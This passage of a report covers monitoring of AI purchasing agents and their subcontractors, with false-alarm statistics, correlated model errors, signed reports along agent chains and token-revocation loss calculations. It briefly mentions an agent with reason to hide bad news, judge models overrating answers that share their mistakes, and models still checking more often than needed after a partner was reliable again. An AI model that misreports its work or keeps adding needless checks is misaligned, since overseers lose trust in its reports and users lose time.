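The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. Each hour it ranks the 40 results from the most to the least surprising and compares the first with a threshold of 0.125%, the second with 0.25%, and so on up to 5%. It raises an alarm for every result up to the last one that passes. This works well when a host changes ten components at once, because the later thresholds are easier to meet. On average, at most 5% of its alarms are false, counting an hour with no alarms as zero. But when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, and each hour has up to a 5% chance of at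 least one, which comes to as many as about 1.2 such hours a day.

A confirmation test is simpler. After an alarm, the company repeats the test on fresh questions and acts only if the component fails again. This reduces false alarms from 9.6 a day to about 35 a year, roughly as many as the real changes. However, if one test has an 80% chance of detecting a change, requiring two failures in a row lowers the chance to 64%, although testing an hour later may still catch a lasting change. The component also continues to work during the confirmation, which may take ten minutes if it starts at once but takes an hour if it waits for the next scheduled test.

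The two tests must also be independent. If they share a test program and an employee has broken it, both will fail. Running a few whole orders is a better confirmation than repeating the same questions, because it also shows whether the change has done any harm.

The company should pause actions it can't undo without waiting for the alarm to be confirmed. It can hold large payments for those ten minutes and let price comparisons continue. Holding a payment does little harm if the alarm is false.

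Automatic responses can cause new problems. Tomašev and colleagues describe a task that passes back and forth between two barely adequate agents, each triggering the next transfer. They suggest a cooldown period before a task can be transferred again.

### Reports about agents the buyer can't see

Suppose E's booking agent passes the last few kilometres of a delivery to a courier, company F. The buyer has no contract with F and can't test F's agent. E may not want to reveal which courier it uses.

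Tomašev and colleagues propose that each company monitor the agent it hired and pass a signed report up the chain. E's agent checks F's work, writes and signs a summary, for example that F completed the delivery with a quality score of 0.87, and includes it in its next status update. The buyer monitors how well E monitors F instead of monitoring F directly.

The signature confirms where the report came from, but the buyer still has to trust that E checked the delivery, that its check can detect a failure, that 0.87 means what the buyer thinks it means, and that E will report bad news. E has a reason not to report it, because it is responsible to the buyer for F's mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify E's monitoring, but then the buyer must trust the certifier too.

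Some failures also go unreported along the chain. Suppose F hires another courier that fails on 5% of deliveries. If F notices and reports 80% of those failures, and E passes on 80% of F's reports, the buyer learns of only 64% of the failures and sees a failure rate of 3.2%.

The buyer can check some of this without relying on E's reports. Staff at its warehouse can see when parcels arrive, and for deliveries to other sites, the buyer can phone a few recipients at random. If 10% of the deliveries that E reports as successful had failed, 20 calls would have an 88% chance of finding at least one failure.

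Tomašev and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let F prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that F applied the agreed price formula to its confidential costs, but not that the parcel arrived.

For very long chains, they propose a "liability firebreak". At a set point, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. The buyer could require this of E before any second subcontractor joins. This would settle in advance who is liable for problems the buyer can't see, though it wouldn't make more of the chain visible to the buyer.

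### Components that fail together

A company might hope that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often both fail on the same order. If each fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If each of the two fails on 5% of orders and the failures are independent, both fail on the same order 0.25% of the time. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 2.6%, more than ten times as often.

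*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

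Buying from different vendors helped only a little. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Accuracy mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5.5 points. A company that picks the best model from each of two vendors may therefore get two models that make much the same mistakes. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

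Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. A judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own vendor. A monitoring system that relies on a model to grade orders can therefore overstate the success rate.

The 60% figure isn't the ρ in the formula. It describes which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong, and says nothing about how often both are wrong. Later studies come closer to what a buyer needs:

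- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the wrong ones tended to agree with one another.
- *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no group of models beat the best single one. Programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models.
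- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have one of 0.1 to 0.3.

These tasks differ a lot from buying filters. Exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer, and surprising events make every forecaster wrong at once. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports a better result for several copies of an agent, running on different models, that voted on the hazard codes of chemical substances. In 36 of the 37 cases where a single copy failed, the vote masked the failure. But the test covered only seven substances, and the paper calls this weak evidence about how correlated the copies' failures are. The one failure that got through followed a server error, which left only two copies to vote.

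*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of companies or model families in a system may overstate its diversity. The buyer should instead measure how much the models' errors overlap, by running both on its own old orders and counting those that both get wrong. An ordinary program that compares a bank account with the supplier file is a better second check than another model, because it doesn't share a model's misreadings.

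Components can also fail at the same time for simpler reasons. The coordinating agent and C's sales agent may both use A's model, and B may rent its machines from the same cloud company as A. The buyer should list the model, host and cloud behind each component, as far as it can find out. A backup for the coordinating agent is much less useful if it depends on the same model, host or cloud.

### Choosing a response

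| Response | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More checks | An unconfirmed alarm about work the buyer can undo | Staff time and slower orders |
| Lower limits | A possible fault in a component that spends money | Employees must handle the larger orders |
| Return to the old version | A confirmed decline after an update | The old version's known faults come back |
| Revocation along the chain | Fraud, or payments that nobody can explain | Work stops, including orders in progress |
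| Notice to partners | A fault that could also harm them | Time, and some embarrassment |

Tomašev and colleagues would choose the response by how reversible the task is, so the buyer doesn't have to start at the top of the table. If E's agent fails to find a delivery slot, the coordinating agent can ask another carrier. An agent that makes a critical and irreversible mistake should stop at once or hand over to a person.

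Extra checks should have an end date, and the buyer should set it in software. In Chen's escape-room game, most models were still checking more often than their lowest rate at the end of an eleven-game run, even when the partner had long been reliable again.

Returning to the old version may be impossible. For example, if D has already converted its records to a new format, the old payment tool may be unable to read them. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) lists the inability to go back as one of four ways a careless upgrade can fail. The others are that the rest of the system calls the new version incorrectly, that existing rules don't cover its actions, and that it behaves worse in unusual cases despite a higher success rate.

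Revoking a permission has to cancel every token that came from it. If the buyer withdraws the coordinating agent's token but forgets the one its server issued to E's agent, E can still collect €500. The server therefore needs a record of which token each one came from. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that revoke tokens automatically when an agent's reputation suddenly drops or software detects suspicious behaviour. Reputation is a risky trigger, because a competitor of C could post false complaints and stop C's orders. A payment request for an account outside the supplier file is a safer one.

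Partners who could lose money need early notice. The notice should state the component and version, when the fault began, which tokens no longer work, and what will happen to orders in progress. D needs this information to stop payments, and E needs it so that a driver doesn't set off with an order nobody will pay for.

### How much a company can lose before a permission ends

Suppose the larger company places 60 orders an hour, worth €500 each. It withdraws an agent's permission, but the payment service checks only whether a token has expired. If the agent received a new token just before the withdrawal, it can continue for the token's whole life:

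5-minute token: 5 orders × €500 = €2,500

24-hour token: 1,440 orders × €500 = €720,000

These are upper limits only if the payment service enforces both the €500 cap and the cap of 60 orders an hour. Without a rate limit, a faulty agent could place a thousand orders in five minutes.

The company also loses money before the withdrawal. The full exposure is

orders per hour × value per order × (time to alarm + time to confirm + token life)

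| Time to alarm | Time to confirm | Token life | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | €37,500 |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 24 hours | €755,000 |
| 24 hours | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | €727,500 |

Short-lived tokens help little if the company takes a day to notice a fault, and the same is true of hourly tests if its tokens stay valid for a day. The company should therefore first shorten whichever of the three periods is longest.

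Short-lived tokens make the company depend more on its authorisation server. An agent that works around the clock needs 288 five-minute tokens a day, and if the server is down for longer than five minutes, every agent stops. The payment service could instead accept longer-lived tokens and check them against its list of revoked ones. If that list is never more than two minutes old, the loss after a token is revoked is at most €1,000, however long the token lasts.

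### Official guidance and the evidence for monitoring

NIST published its report on monitoring, AI 800-4, in March 2026. For the report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. The buyer's test orders mostly belong to the first category, and outages at A or B belong to the second.

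The report documents problems but doesn't propose solutions. Participants told NIST that they lacked trusted standards, baselines, and thresholds for deciding when a deviation needs a response. Logs were scattered across different systems. Correct answers to compare with a system's output often arrived late or not at all, as when the buyer learns that a filter is wrong only after an engineer tries to fit it. Participants also disagreed about how often to monitor (one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"), and the report doesn't provide an official testing schedule.

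Reid and colleagues are more helpful on who can act. They distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The buyer governs its own two agents and can suspend them at any time. With C, D and E it can do only what their agreements allow, so before anything goes wrong it has to negotiate the right to logs, test modes and prompt notice. It can do little about an unknown agent on the open internet except refuse to deal with it.

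There is little direct evidence that monitoring whole systems catches failures earlier. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published cases, but didn't compare companies that monitor with companies that don't. Chen and colleagues showed that better records help to explain a failure, but they only studied failures that someone had already noticed. A company's own tests can also miss problems, as in August 2025, when users noticed a decline in Claude that Anthropic's tests did not detect.

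The buyer can gather some of its own evidence by running a drill. In a test copy of the system, one employee secretly introduces a fault, such as a payment tool that expects cents or a weaker document-reading model. The buyer then measures how long it takes for an alarm to go off, for someone to find the source, and for every token to stop working. It can use those times instead of guesses in the exposure formula.
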